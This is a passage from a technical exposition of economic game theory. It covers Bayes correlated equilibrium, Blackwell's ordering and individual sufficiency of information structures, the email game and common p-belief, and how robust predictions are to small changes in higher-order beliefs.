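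When the cost is small enough, whether accepting is ICR depends only on which combinations of types and states the players think possible and on who gains in each. Morris and Skiadas point out that, if the payments depend only on the signals, the players' wealth and attitudes to risk don't matter either. In the investment game, investing is ICR only if the probability of success reaches c/x. Allowing signals about payoffs can raise that probability, so it changes the prediction in the investment game but not in trade.

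### Matching one's own payoff type

The linear game of Bergemann and Morris has I players. Each knows his own payoff type θᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, and thinks that every combination of the others' payoff types is possible. He chooses an action aᵢ between 0 and 1, and his best response is

aᵢ = θᵢ + γ E[Σ (aⱼ − θⱼ)],

with the sum running over the other players. If this is below 0 or above 1, he chooses the nearest action allowed. He wants to match his own payoff type but adjusts for how far he expects the others to depart from theirs. If γ is positive, he moves in the same direction as they do. If it is negative, he moves in the opposite direction.

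Player i's departure is dᵢ = aᵢ − θᵢ. Initially nobody can depart by more than 1. If nobody departs by more than d, the others' departures sum to at most (I − 1)d in absolute value, so player i departs by at most |γ|(I − 1)d. After k rounds of deletion, his BFR actions therefore lie within (|γ|(I − 1))ᵏ of θᵢ. With γ = 0.4 and three players, each round multiplies this bound by 0.8, so it falls to about 0.11 after ten rounds and 0.012 after twenty.

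So if |γ| is below 1/(I − 1), the only BFR action is aᵢ = θᵢ. Otherwise every action survives, because a player can conjecture that the others all have payoff type 0 and choose 1, or all have payoff type 1 and choose 0. Bergemann and Morris extend the result to more general games, where the BFR action is unique as long as players are not too sensitive to the others' payoff types.

Under a common prior, there is a unique BCE for every γ between −1 and 1/(I − 1). We can prove this by adding up the players' conditions, as we did for trade. Let Sᵢ be the sum of the other players' departures. Player i would like to depart by γE[Sᵢ], given his type and his recommendation. If that would take him below 0 or above 1, he stops at the limit, so he departs in the same direction but by less. In both cases dᵢ² ≤ γdᵢE[Sᵢ]. Averaging over types and recommendations and adding over the players gives

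E[Σ dᵢ²] ≤ γ E[Σ dᵢSᵢ].

Since Σ dᵢSᵢ = (Σ dᵢ)² − Σ dᵢ², this is the same as

(1 + γ) E[Σ dᵢ²] ≤ γ E[(Σ dᵢ)²].

If γ is between −1 and 0, the left side can't be negative and the right side can't be positive, so every departure is zero. If γ is positive, then because (Σ dᵢ)² is at most I Σ dᵢ², a nonzero departure would require 1 + γ ≤ γI, which is false when γ is below 1/(I − 1).

Bergemann and Morris rely on a potential, a function whose change when one player switches actions equals the change in that player's own payoff. Here we can give every player the payoff

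v = −Σ dᵢ² + γ Σ dᵢSᵢ,

which leads to the best response above and is its own potential. (The 2017 article prints −γ in this formula, which would reverse the direction of the adjustment.) The function v is strictly concave exactly when γ is between −1 and 1/(I − 1). In games with known payoffs, a strictly concave smooth potential on compact strategy sets guarantees a unique correlated equilibrium, as Abraham Neyman proved in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997). Other conditions for uniqueness come from Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, who ask when a game has a single outcome even if the players can delegate their choices to an intermediary such as a platform or a cartel.

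With two players, the conditions for a unique BFR action and a unique BCE are both that γ lies between −1 and 1. With more players, the conditions differ when γ is negative. For example, with three players and γ = −0.75, there is a unique BCE, but every action is BFR because |γ|(I − 1) = 1.5, which exceeds 1.

To see why, suppose player 1 has payoff type 0 and chooses 1 because he is certain that players 2 and 3 have payoff type 1 and choose 0. Player 2, with payoff type 1, would choose 0 if he were certain that players 1 and 3 had payoff type 0 and chose 1. So player 1 expects player 3 to depart downwards, but thinks player 2 expects player 3 to depart upwards. Players with a common prior can't always disagree in this way.

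### Payoff information or the common prior

Under ICR a player can't be certain that both others have payoff type 1 unless his type already is. Suppose the payoff types are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, there are three players, and γ = −0.75. If nobody can depart by more than m, a player with payoff type θⱼ can go down by at most θⱼ or m, whichever is smaller. This is m − m²/2 on average, so another player can go up by at most

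2 × 0.75 × (m − m²/2).

Starting from m = 1, this limit falls to 0.75, then to about 0.70, and converges to 2/3. The same limit applies to downward departures. A player with payoff type 0 can therefore choose any action up to 2/3 under ICR.

If γ = 0.75, the limit under ICR is again 2/3, but now an equilibrium reaches it. If each player chooses θᵢ + 2/3, or 1 when that is lower, the average departure is 4/9, and 2 × 0.75 × 4/9 = 2/3, so everyone is best responding. Signals about payoffs allow larger departures. Suppose a public announcement reveals whether all three payoff types are below 1/3. If they are, everyone can choose 1, because the others' departures then add up to more than 4/3 and each player wants to depart by at least 1. If they are not, everyone can match his own payoff type.

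The highest action that a player with payoff type 0 can take is then:

| γ | BIBCE | BCE | ICR | BFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

With γ = 0.75, as in the investment game, the players want to move together and can all expect the same departure, so dropping the common prior doesn't raise the limit, but allowing signals about payoffs does. With γ = −0.75, such signals make no difference as long as the players share a prior. Once they don't, an analyst has to allow for large departures, and for larger ones still if the signals may inform the players about each other's payoff types. (In his slides, Morris also mentions equilibria in which everyone chooses 0 or everyone chooses 1 as soon as a positive γ reaches 1/(I − 1). With uniform types and no extra signals, this requires γ to be at least 2/(I − 1), because the others'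 average departure is only 1/2 even if they all choose 1.)

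## When one information structure constrains behaviour more than another

An analyst who uses Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) starts from the least he thinks the players know and allows for anything more. The more he can assume they know, the narrower his prediction should be. In the investment game, uninformed players could invest with probability up to 3/4, and players with noisy signals only up to 9/16. To say in general which information structures lead to narrower predictions, we need a way to compare them that works in every game. Blackwell found one for a single decision maker in the early 1950s.

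### One decision maker

Suppose an investor acts alone. The state is good with probability 1/4, and investing earns him 2 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. If he sees a signal that is correct with probability 3/4, he invests after g and earns 3/16 on average. If he gets only the careless assistant's version, which is correct with probability 5/8, he still invests after g but earns only 1/32.

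The assistant's version is a garbling of the original signal, so it can't be more useful in any other decision either. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse. For any two signals X and Y about the state, the following statements are equivalent:

- Y is a garbling of X, that is, X with noise added. (Statisticians say that X is sufficient for Y.)
- Someone who sees X can bring about every joint distribution of states and actions that he could bring about by seeing Y.
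- In every decision problem, his highest expected payoff with X is at least as high as with Y.

The first statement implies the second, because a person who sees X can add the noise himself and then act as he would with Y. The second implies the third. To show that the second implies the first, let the available actions be the names of Y's signals. Someone who sees Y can name his signal, so by the second statement someone who sees X can produce the same joint distribution of names and states. His rule for choosing a name after each signal of X is the required noise.

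The third statement implies the second because the joint distributions the decision maker can produce with X form a convex set. If one of Y's distributions lay outside this set, a plane would separate it from the set. That plane would define payoffs for which the distribution is better on average than anything he can achieve with X, which contradicts the third statement.

Many pairs of signals can't be ranked. The engineer described earlier never reports a flaw in a good project and reports one in half of the bad ones. The investor earns 1/8 by investing whenever there is no report, so he prefers the signal that is correct with probability 3/4, which is worth 3/16. If the good state paid 4 instead of 2, he would prefer the engineer's reports, which would be worth 5/8, compared with 9/16 for the signal.

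### Two effects of information in a game

When several people interact, more information can make all of them worse off. In the trading example, the two farmers both gain on average by agreeing to help whichever has the worse harvest. If both learn beforehand who will need help, the other farmer refuses to agree, and both get nothing. Bergemann and Morris cite similar observations in papers going back to Jack Hirshleifer's in 1971, and conclude that information structures can't be ranked by their value in games as they can for one person.

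Bergemann and Morris explain the difficulty by separating two effects of new signals. The signals let players base their actions on more things, including the state and each other's signals, so the players could reach more outcomes if they were willing to. But each player must be willing to act as planned after every signal, so new signals also add conditions that an equilibrium must meet. The matching signs raised the players' payoff from 1/2 to 1 through the first effect, while the farmers lose their agreement through the second.

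BCE isolates the second effect because it already allows the players to receive any additional signals. Giving them more information to start with therefore can't make new outcomes possible and can only add obedience conditions.

### Individual sufficiency

Let S be an information structure with types T and distribution π, and S′ another with types T′ and distribution π′, for the same players and states. A combination of the two gives each player i a pair (tᵢ, t′ᵢ). Its joint distribution ρ(t, t′ | θ) must give π when we sum over t′, and π′ when we sum over t. There are usually many combinations, because π and π′ don't determine how the signals in the two structures are correlated with each other.

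S is individually sufficient for S′ if there is a combination in which, for every player i,

ρ(t′ᵢ | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) = fᵢ(t′ᵢ | tᵢ),

so that the probability of his signal in S′ depends on his own signal in S and on nothing else. This is the definition as Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2026), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, restate it. They use it to test what airlines know about their competitors. With one player it reduces to Blackwell's condition.

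The condition applies to each player separately. Each t′ᵢ must be a noisy version of tᵢ, but the noise may be correlated across players in a way that depends on the state. The structure in which everyone learns the state is individually sufficient for every other structure, because tᵢ already reveals θ and t₋ᵢ. Every structure is individually sufficient for the null structure, whose signals never vary.

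The matching signs and the null structure are individually sufficient for each other. It is trivial that the signs are individually sufficient for the null structure. The null structure is individually sufficient for the signs because each player's own sign is independent of the state. The definition requires only this, so the condition holds even though the two signs together reveal the state.

This example also shows that the others' signals in the condition have to be those in S. The survey by Bergemann and Morris informally describes the condition as one on a player's beliefs about the state and the others' signals in S′. Under that reading, the null structure would not be individually sufficient for the signs, because a player who sees + learns something about how the other's sign is related to the state.

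A structure in which only player 1 learns the state can't be ranked against one in which only player 2 does. For the first to be individually sufficient for the second, player 2's signal in the second would have to be independent of the state given his signal in the first. This is impossible, because his signal in the first is uninformative and his signal in the second is the state itself. The reverse comparison fails for the same reason. In the investment game, player 1 invests with probability at most 1/4 in the first structure and at most 3/4 in the second, and the limits for player 2 are reversed.

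These two pairs show that what the players know jointly is a poor guide to individual sufficiency. The null structure is individually sufficient for the signs even though the players jointly know less under it. In the other pair, the players jointly know the state under both structures, yet neither structure is individually sufficient for the other.

Neither the noisy structure nor the shared draw is an expansion of the other, and they can't be ranked either. Each player's signal is equally accurate in both, and any noise would make it less accurate. Ranking the structures would therefore require each player's signal in one to be identical to his signal in the other. This is impossible, because the players' signals always agree with each other only in the shared draw.

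### The theorem

The main result on this order in Bergemann and Morris's 2016 article is that S is individually sufficient for S′ if and only if, in every basic game, every BCE outcome under S is also a BCE outcome under S′. An outcome here is the probability of each action profile in each state, averaged over the players' types.

To prove that individual sufficiency is enough, let σ be a BCE under S. We construct a decision rule σ′ for S′ with the same outcome. A mediator who sees the types t′ and the state θ draws a type profile t from the combination, with probability ρ(t | t′, θ), and then recommends actions according to σ(a | t, θ):

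σ′(a | t′, θ) = Σ ρ(t | t′, θ) σ(a | t, θ), summed over t.

Averaged over t′, the drawn profile t has the distribution π(t | θ), so the outcome is the same as under σ. We still have to check obedience. Consider a player of type t′ᵢ who hears aᵢ and thinks about switching to aᵢ′. Write Δuᵢ for what he gains by obeying instead of switching, given the others' actions and the state. His obedience condition is

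Σ ψ(θ) ρ(t, t′ | θ) σ((aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | t, θ) Δuᵢ ≥ 0,

summed over t, t′₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ and θ. Adding up ρ(t, t′ | θ) over t′₋ᵢ gives π(t | θ) fᵢ(t′ᵢ | tᵢ), by individual sufficiency. The left side therefore equals

Σ fᵢ(t′ᵢ | tᵢ) [Σ ψ(θ) π(t | θ) σ((aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | t, θ) Δuᵢ],

where the outer sum runs over tᵢ and the inner one over t₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ and θ. Each expression in brackets is the obedience condition of σ for type tᵢ, so it is at least zero. The weights fᵢ are at least zero too, so σ′ is obedient. If the noise could depend on the state or on the others' types, we couldn't take fᵢ outside the brackets, and the proof would fail.

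For the converse, we need a game whose outcomes show exactly what the players believe. Let each player announce the name of a type in S and a probability distribution bᵢ over the state and the names that the others announce. If the others announce t₋ᵢ and the state is θ, he gets

2bᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ) − Σ bᵢ(t̃₋ᵢ, θ̃)²,

with the sum running over all combinations of names and states. A player with belief μ does best by announcing bᵢ = μ, because any other announcement costs him, on average, the sum of the squared differences between bᵢ and μ. The name he announces doesn't affect his own payoff. So under S there is an equilibrium in which every player announces his true type and his true interim belief.

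Suppose that some BCE σ′ under S′ has the same outcome. Then the types t′ and the names that σ′ recommends form a combination of S′ and S. A player of type t′ᵢ who hears that he should announce the name tᵢ and the belief of that type will obey only if he now holds exactly that belief. His type t′ᵢ therefore tells him nothing about the state and the others' names beyond what tᵢ tells him, so S is individually sufficient for S′. If S isn't individually sufficient for S′, the outcome can't be a BCE outcome under S′. (A basic game has finitely many actions, so the players must choose their announcements from a finite list, but a list that is fine enough still works.)

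For example, an uninformed player in this game always announces 1/4 for the good state. A player who has seen a noisy signal would announce 1/2 after g and 1/10 after b. No further information can make him willing to announce 1/4 in every case, because extra signals can't make him forget what he already knows.

### How the limit falls as signals improve

If the players' signals in the investment game are independent given the state and correct with probability q, a structure with a higher q is individually sufficient for one with a lower q, because each player can add independent noise to his own signal. The argument that gave 3/4 and 9/16 shows that a player invests with probability at most (6 − 5q)/4 if q is at least 3/5, and at most 3/4 if q is lower. In the table below, the last column shows this limit, and the middle column shows the highest probability of investing in an equilibrium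 without extra signals.

| Accuracy of each signal | Without extra signals | With any extra signals under a common prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (no information) | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3/5 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 5/8 | 0 | 23/32 |
| 3/4 | 3/8 | 9/16 |
| 9/10 | 3/10 | 3/8 |
| 1 (state revealed) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Without extra signals, better information first raises investment and then lowers it, but the limit in the last column never rises. A government that wanted to encourage investment by choosing what investors learn would therefore prefer investors who know little.

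Signals with an accuracy of 3/5 or less don't lower the limit. A player who sees only such a signal assigns the good state a probability of at most 1/3, even after g, so he has no strict reason to invest. Bergemann and Morris find the same pattern in their one-firm example, where prior information restricts the designer only when it would change the firm's action.

The theorem needs the words "in every basic game". For the investor who acts alone, a signal of accuracy 3/5 gives exactly the same BCE outcomes as no signal, even though having no signal is not sufficient for having one. Han and colleagues omit these words when they restate the theorem, but this doesn't affect their test, which relies only on the direction of the theorem that holds in each game separately.

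### Expansions up to belief hierarchies

If S is an expansion of S′, each player's type in S includes his type in S′, so S is individually sufficient for S′. The converse is true only if we ignore differences that don't affect the players' belief hierarchies, meaning their beliefs about the state, about each other's beliefs, and so on. According to Bergemann and Morris, two structures are individually sufficient for each other exactly when they have the same belief hierarchies, as the null structure and the matching signs do. In general, S is individually sufficient for S′ if and only if S has the same belief hierarchies as some expansion of S′.

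The combination in the definition is that expansion, because it gives each player his type in S as a signal in addition to his type in S′. Once he knows tᵢ, his type t′ᵢ gives him no further information about the state or t₋ᵢ. The combination is therefore also a payoff-irrelevant expansion of S, and such expansions leave belief hierarchies unchanged.

Han and colleagues therefore treat structures with the same hierarchies as one, arguing that they lead to the same beliefs and hence the same actions, so data can't distinguish them. This is too strong for the structures by themselves, because players can coordinate better with the matching signs than in the null structure. The two become indistinguishable only when the analyst allows for extra signals, as BCE does.

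### Comparing equilibria without further signals

Gossner orders information structures differently, by what each can support by itself. He calls one structure richer than another if, in every game, it supports every correlated equilibrium distribution that the other supports. He proves that this holds exactly when the poorer structure is "faithfully reproducible" from the richer one, meaning that the players can use the information they have to compute new information that reproduces what the poorer structure would have given them.

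The game of chicken shows that one information structure need not be richer than another just because each player can work out his old signal from his new one. Suppose the mediator announces both players' recommendations publicly instead of privately. Each player still learns his own recommendation, but the players must now play one of the three Nash equilibria after each announcement, so they can no longer get 5 each. The public announcement is therefore not richer than the private recommendations. Individual sufficiency treats both structures as equivalent to the null structure, because chicken has only one payoff state and so there is nothing to learn about it.

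If the players have the same payoffs, information no longer conflicts with incentives. Any strategies that maximise the common payoff are an equilibrium, so players can always ignore additional signals. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, rank structures by the highest payoff they make possible in such games, under several solution concepts that differ in how much the players can communicate. For each concept, they characterise the order by a kind of map, possibly noisy, from the signals of one structure to those of the other. Under Nash equilibrium, the matching signs rank strictly above the null structure because they allow a higher payoff in the game with α and β.

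Bergemann and Morris write that in common-interest games, a structure that is higher in their order makes more outcomes attainable. The signs are a counterexample if the players have only the signals in the structure, since the null structure is individually sufficient for the signs but gives a lower payoff. The claim holds for the highest payoff if the players may also receive payoff-irrelevant signals. A mediator can then use the combination to draw the signals the players would have seen in S′ and base his recommendations on them, and no player learns anything new about the state from his own recommendation.

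The follow-up paper, *Garbling of signals and outcome equivalence* (2013), shows when two information structures lead to exactly the same equilibrium outcomes under Nash equilibrium, one form of correlated equilibrium, and the belief-invariant Bayesian solution. This again depends on which garblings turn one structure into the other.

In zero-sum games, information can't hurt the player who gets it, even if the opponent knows that he has it. He can still use any strategy he had before, so the payoff he can guarantee himself, which is the value of the game, doesn't fall. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel credit Marcin Pęski with a complete characterisation, for finite probability spaces, of when one structure is better than another for the maximising player (player 1), and they extend it to infinite spaces. The maximiser is better off when he knows more and when his opponent knows less. Pęski's order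 can therefore rank "only player 1 informed" above "only player 2 informed" for player 1, which individual sufficiency can't do.

Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, also compare sources of information, but theirs can choose what to reveal. An oracle, such as a weather forecaster or a rating agency, makes public announcements to players with fixed private information. One oracle dominates another if, for every game and every way the second might announce what he knows, the first can announce in a way that leads to exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes. A larger set would not be enough, because an oracle can't choose which equilibrium the players will play, and the larger set might include worse ones.

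Their example has two rock bands that must decide whether to perform today or tomorrow, when a storm will come on one of the two days. There are four equally likely states. In n₁ and n₂ the storm comes today, and in s₁ and s₂ it comes tomorrow. Each band and each forecaster knows only which of their own groups contains the true state:

| | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| Band 1 | {n₁, s₂}, {n₂, s₁} |
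| Band 2 | {n₁}, {s₁}, {n₂, s₂} |
| Forecaster 1 | {n₁, s₁}, {n₂}, {s₂} |
| Forecaster 2 | {n₁, n₂}, {s₁, s₂} |

Forecaster 2 can only reveal the day of the storm to everyone or say nothing. Forecaster 1 can achieve the same, but he can also announce only whether the state is in {n₁, s₁} or {n₂, s₂}. Band 1 then knows the state, while band 2 learns nothing new and is still unsure of the day if the state is n₂ or s₂. In that case there is an equilibrium in which band 1 earns $1.8 million on average and band 2 earns $450,000. If both knew the day, each would earn $1 million.

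If forecasters can't randomise, forecaster 1 therefore dominates forecaster 2, although his groups don't refine the other's. If they can, neither dominates the other. Lagziel and colleagues prove that with randomisation, when the players' private information doesn't make any part of the state space common knowledge, as it doesn't here, one forecaster dominates another only if his groups refine the other's, so that he always knows everything the other knows. This condition is much stricter than Blackwell's because a forecaster has to match the other's announcements in every game without adding or losing any equilibrium outcomes.

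### Knowing more and knowing everything someone else knows

Being better informed than another person can mean having more accurate information, or knowing everything the other person knows and possibly more. The difference hardly matters for two people. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey showed in 1978 that if one signal is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense, we can always arrange for the person with the better signal to see the other one too without changing the accuracy of either. The expansion that restored the original signal to someone who had only the assistant's version is an example.

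Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022), in *Information Hierarchies*, show that this can fail for a larger group. Suppose a clerk reports to two managers, who both report to a director. There are two equally likely states. The table shows what probability each person might give to state 1, and how often:

| | Probability given to state 1 (how often) |
|---|---|
| Clerk | 1/6 (1/2), 5/6 (1/2) |
| First manager | 1/6 (3/5), 1 (2/5) |
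| Second manager | 0 (3/8), 2/3 (1/8), 5/6 (1/2) |
| Director | 0 (2/5), 1/2 (1/5), 1 (2/5) |

Both managers are better informed than the clerk in Blackwell's sense, and the director is better informed than either manager. But they can't all know everything their subordinates know. If they did, a superior's probability would have to equal his subordinate's on average, for every probability the subordinate might hold.

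Suppose the clerk says 1/6. The first manager's probability must average 1/6 and is never lower, so it is 1/6. The director is certain of state 1 whenever the first manager is, and in no other case, so he can't be certain of it when the clerk says 1/6.

When the clerk says 5/6, the second manager must say 5/6 too, because he never gives a higher probability. That accounts for all the cases in which he says 5/6, so when the clerk says 1/6, the second manager says 0 or 2/3, and he says 2/3 a quarter of the time. In those cases the director's probability must average 2/3. The director's only probability that high is 1, so he must sometimes be certain of state 1, which contradicts the first argument.

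Brooks and colleagues prove that such a ranking can always be arranged, whatever the signals, exactly when its graph is a forest, meaning that there is at most one path between any two people. The clerk and the director are connected by two paths, one through each manager, so the arrangement can fail. It never fails in an organisation with a single chain of command. Similarly, an analyst who has ranked several information structures can treat any one of them as the result of adding signals to a lower one, but can't always do so for all of them at once.

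Blackwell's order also assumes that a person has no other source of information. The messenger in the earlier example repeats or reverses the result of a coin toss depending on the state. His message is uninformative by itself, so a signal that is correct with probability 3/4 is better in Blackwell's sense. But to someone who already knows how the coin landed, the message reveals the state. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) determine when one signal is more valuable than another whatever a person's preferences and whatever other signals he can see. Every realisation of the better signal must reveal either the state or the realisation of the other signal.

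## How small changes in higher-order beliefs change predictions

A prediction that allows for every expansion holds however little the analyst knows about the players' information. But the analyst often has an information structure that he believes is nearly right. Whether predictions based on it are also nearly right depends on how closeness is defined for beliefs about beliefs.

### The email game

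Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) studies two players who need to coordinate when only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. The same information structure can be used in the investment game, where investing costs 1 and the state is good with probability 1/4. Player 1 learns the state. If it is good, his computer automatically sends player 2 a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability 1/100, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player sees only how many messages his own computer has sent.

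In the good state, the computers send 100 messages on average. If each has sent 50, player 1 knows that the state is good, knows that player 2 knows it, knows that player 2 knows that player 1 knows it, and so on, up to 99 repetitions of "knows".

Let joint success return 1.5, so that a player needs a 2/3 chance of success to invest. If the good state were common knowledge, there would be an equilibrium in which both invest and gain 0.5 each. With the messages, nobody ever invests:

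1. If player 1's computer has sent nothing, he knows that the state is bad and stays out.
2. If player 2's computer has sent nothing, either the state is bad or the first message got lost. He gives the good state probability 1/301 and stays out.
3. If player 1's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost or player 2's confirmation did. The first loss is slightly more likely, with probability 100/199, and then player 2 stays out. Investing succeeds with probability at most 99/199, so player 1 stays out.
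4. If player 2's computer has sent one message, he gives probability 100/199 to that message having been lost, in which case player 1 stays out. So he stays out too, and the same reasoning applies to every higher number.

A more reliable network doesn't help the players coordinate on investing, because the probability that a player's own last message got lost never falls below 1/2. Raising the return on joint success to 3 does help, because a player then needs only a 1/3 chance that the other invests. The argument fails at step 3, and there is an equilibrium in which each player invests as soon as his computer has sent a message.

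### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet's common p-belief explains why the return matters. Oyama's (2015) lecture slides, *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, present their theory. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, every player gives it probability at least p. An event E is common p-belief if some p-evident event occurs and, whenever that event occurs, every player gives E probability at least p.

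Repeated common p-belief, which determines who can invest in the noisy structure, differs from common p-belief only if players doubt E itself. In the email game, a player whose computer has sent a message is certain of the good state, so the two are the same there. Once both computers have sent a message, the good state is common p-belief for every p up to 99/199, but not for any higher p, however many messages get through.

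Oyama's slides show how common p-belief supports an equilibrium. Suppose the analyst's model has known payoffs and an equilibrium in which each player's action is best for him whenever he thinks the others will play their part with probability at least p. In the investment game with a good state, p is 1 divided by the return. Now suppose the players are unsure whether the analyst's payoffs are the true ones. Let them play the original equilibrium whenever it is common p-belief that these payoffs are true, and let the remaining types play any equilibrium of the game among themselves, given how the others play. Each player who is supposed to play the original equilibrium thinks with probability at least p that the others will play it too, so he is willing to play it.

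Any strict equilibrium, in which a player who deviates alone is worse off, has this property for some p below 1. So it survives if, with high probability, the payoffs are common p-belief for p close to 1.

Common p-belief is easier to achieve than the email game suggests. Suppose the players exchange no messages, but each sees an independent signal that is correct with probability 99/100. A player who sees the favourable signal, g, assigns probability 0.96 to the event that the state is good and the other player also saw g. With a return of 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which both invest after seeing g, whereas in the email game they do not invest even after a hundred confirmations.

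Morris shows that more information can also destroy common p-belief. Suppose the bad state has probability 1/100 and neither player learns anything. Then the good state is common 0.99-belief, and both can invest. If the players instead receive messages as in the email game, the good state is never common p-belief for any p of at least 1/2, and with a return of 1.5 nobody invests.

### How often the argument spreads

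Atsushi Kajii and Morris asked in 1997 which equilibria survive every such change. Payoffs are known in the analyst's model. In a nearby game, there is a high probability that the players know these payoffs are correct. An equilibrium is robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium that leads to the same actions with high probability.

For two players they proved a bound. If the probability that both know the state to be good is 1 − δ, then for any p below 1/2 the probability that this is common p-belief is at least

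1 − δ (1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

For a return of 3, p is 1/3 and the bound is 1 − 2δ. If there is a 99% probability that both players know the state is good, some equilibrium has both investing at least 98% of the time, whatever they believe about each other's beliefs. The bound becomes useless as p approaches 1/2, and the email structure shows that no such bound is possible when p is above 1/2. So when the good state is known, both investing is robust if the return is above 2, but not if it is below 2.

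### When every rationalizable action can be the only one

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2007 by looking at one type at a time. They count two types as close if their beliefs nearly agree up to some high order. They also assume that every action is strictly dominant in some payoff state, so that no assumption about payoffs is common knowledge.

Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, summarises their two results. First, any interim correlated rationalizable (ICR) action of a type is the only ICR action of some type close to it. Second, almost all types, in a topological sense, have only one ICR action.

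Suppose the investment game also has an "excellent" state, in which investing earns 1 whatever the other player does. If the players are commonly certain that the state is good, both actions are ICR. Now consider a sequence of types for each player, where type 1 is certain that the state is excellent, type 2 is certain that the state is good and that the other player is type 1, type 3 is certain that the state is good and that the other player is type 2, and so on. Type 1 has to invest, so type 2 does too, and so does every later type, even though type 100's first 99 orders of beliefs are the same as under common certainty of the good state. If type 1 is instead certain that the state is bad, type 100 has to stay out by the same argument.

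A theory that selects one of several ICR actions, for example investing because both players prefer that outcome, is therefore wrong about some types arbitrarily close to the type it was meant for.

This is compatible with the Kajii–Morris bound. With a return of 3, some types close to common certainty of the good state have to stay out, but under a common prior in which both players know the good state with probability 1 − δ, such types occur with probability at most 2δ. An analyst can ignore them when predicting average behaviour over many similar projects, but can't rule them out when predicting a particular pair's behaviour by measuring finitely many orders of belief.

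The original investment game has no excellent state, so investing is never dominant. Staying out is therefore ICR for every type, and no change in beliefs can force a player to invest. In 2013, Antonio Penta studied games like this one, in which some assumptions about payoffs remain common knowledge. He considered the actions that are uniquely ICR for some type. If such an action is ICR for a given type and is a best response to a conjecture that the others play only such actions, then it is the only ICR action for some type nearby. In the investment game, staying out meets these conditions, but investing does not.

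Yi-Chun Chen and colleagues found exact conditions for such games in 2022, and Wang extends them to games with several stages. Every ICR action can become the only one if and only if each such action is uniquely ICR for some type with the same hard information about payoffs. This condition fails here because investing is not uniquely ICR for any type. Uniqueness for almost all types requires only that every type has at least one ICR action that is uniquely ICR for some type. This weaker condition holds here because staying out is always available.

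An analyst who is sure that investing alone is never profitable can predict that nobody invests, and this will not contradict the behaviour of any nearby type. The prediction is odd if joint success returns 100, so a prediction can be robust in this sense without being likely.

Games with several stages need a different definition of richness, because a strategy can't strictly dominate another that differs from it only at points that play may never reach. Penta adapted both results to such games in 2012, and Wang drops the richness assumption entirely. One of Wang's applications is to two players who are unsure whether the other will see their action before choosing, which Penta and Peio Zuazo-Garin had studied in 2022. Whatever form this uncertainty takes, a robust prediction is that each player chooses either the action he would commit to if the other could see it or the best reply to the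 action the other would commit to.

If both investors know that the state is good, an investor whose choice the other can see would invest, since the other would then follow. Doubts about payoffs can make investors stay out, while doubts about whether choices are visible lead to the prediction that they invest. An analyst therefore has to decide which of his assumptions the players might doubt.

### When two information structures are close

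Bergemann and colleagues look for the right way to define closeness between whole information structures. They treat a structure as a common prior over payoff states and belief hierarchies, and use the belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium (BIBCE) as their solution concept.

Two structures can't be compared by looking for types they share. If each player's signal is correct with probability 0.75, a favourable signal raises his probability for the good state to 0.5. If it is correct with probability 0.76, a favourable signal raises that probability to 0.514. The two structures have no belief hierarchy in common. In their slides, Bergemann and colleagues point out that any two different structures have no belief hierarchy in common if neither can be split into smaller ones.

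They therefore allow a tolerance ε. For structures P and P′, let T(ε) be the set of all combinations of a state and belief hierarchies that lie within ε of one that can occur under P and within ε of one that can occur under P′. Differences at low orders of belief count for more than differences at high orders. Write C¹⁻ᵋ(T(ε)) for the event that T(ε) is common (1 − ε)-belief. The distance between the structures is the smallest ε (strictly, the infimum) for which

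P(C¹⁻ᵋ(T(ε))) ≥ 1 − ε and P′(C¹⁻ᵋ(T(ε))) ≥ 1 − ε.

Two structures are therefore close if, under both of them, it is very likely to be nearly common knowledge that the players' beliefs are close to beliefs possible under either structure. (This distance violates the triangle inequality, but a variant of it is a proper metric and leads to the same notion of convergence.)

The distance between the email structure and one in which both players simply learn the state stays above some positive number, however rarely messages get lost. If player 1's computer has sent one message, he assigns probability of about 1/2 to player 2 being almost certain that the state is bad. No type has such a belief when both players learn the state, so for small ε this type lies outside T(ε). If player 2's computer has also sent one message, he can't be confident that he isn't facing this type, and each type with more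 messages is similarly unsure about the type before it. T(ε) is therefore never common (1 − ε)-belief in the good state, which has probability 1/4. By contrast, if each player sees an independent signal of the state, the distance falls to zero as the signals become perfectly accurate.

The email structure needs infinitely many types to produce this effect. The distance amounts to an ordinary comparison of probabilities if the possible types come from a fixed finite list, if there is only one player, or if the players' types are independent.

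The main theorem is that this is the coarsest notion of closeness under which equilibrium outcomes vary continuously in every base game. Outcomes vary continuously if, whenever two structures are close, every BIBCE outcome under one is close to the outcome of an approximate BIBCE under the other. In an approximate BIBCE, players may lose a small amount of payoff by obeying their recommendations. The coarsest notion counts as many structures as possible as close. Under any notion that doesn't imply it, two structures would count as close even though their outcomes differ in some game.

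The proof that close structures have close outcomes starts with a BIBCE of one structure. Similar types in the other structure follow it wherever it is nearly common knowledge that beliefs are close, and the remaining types play best responses.

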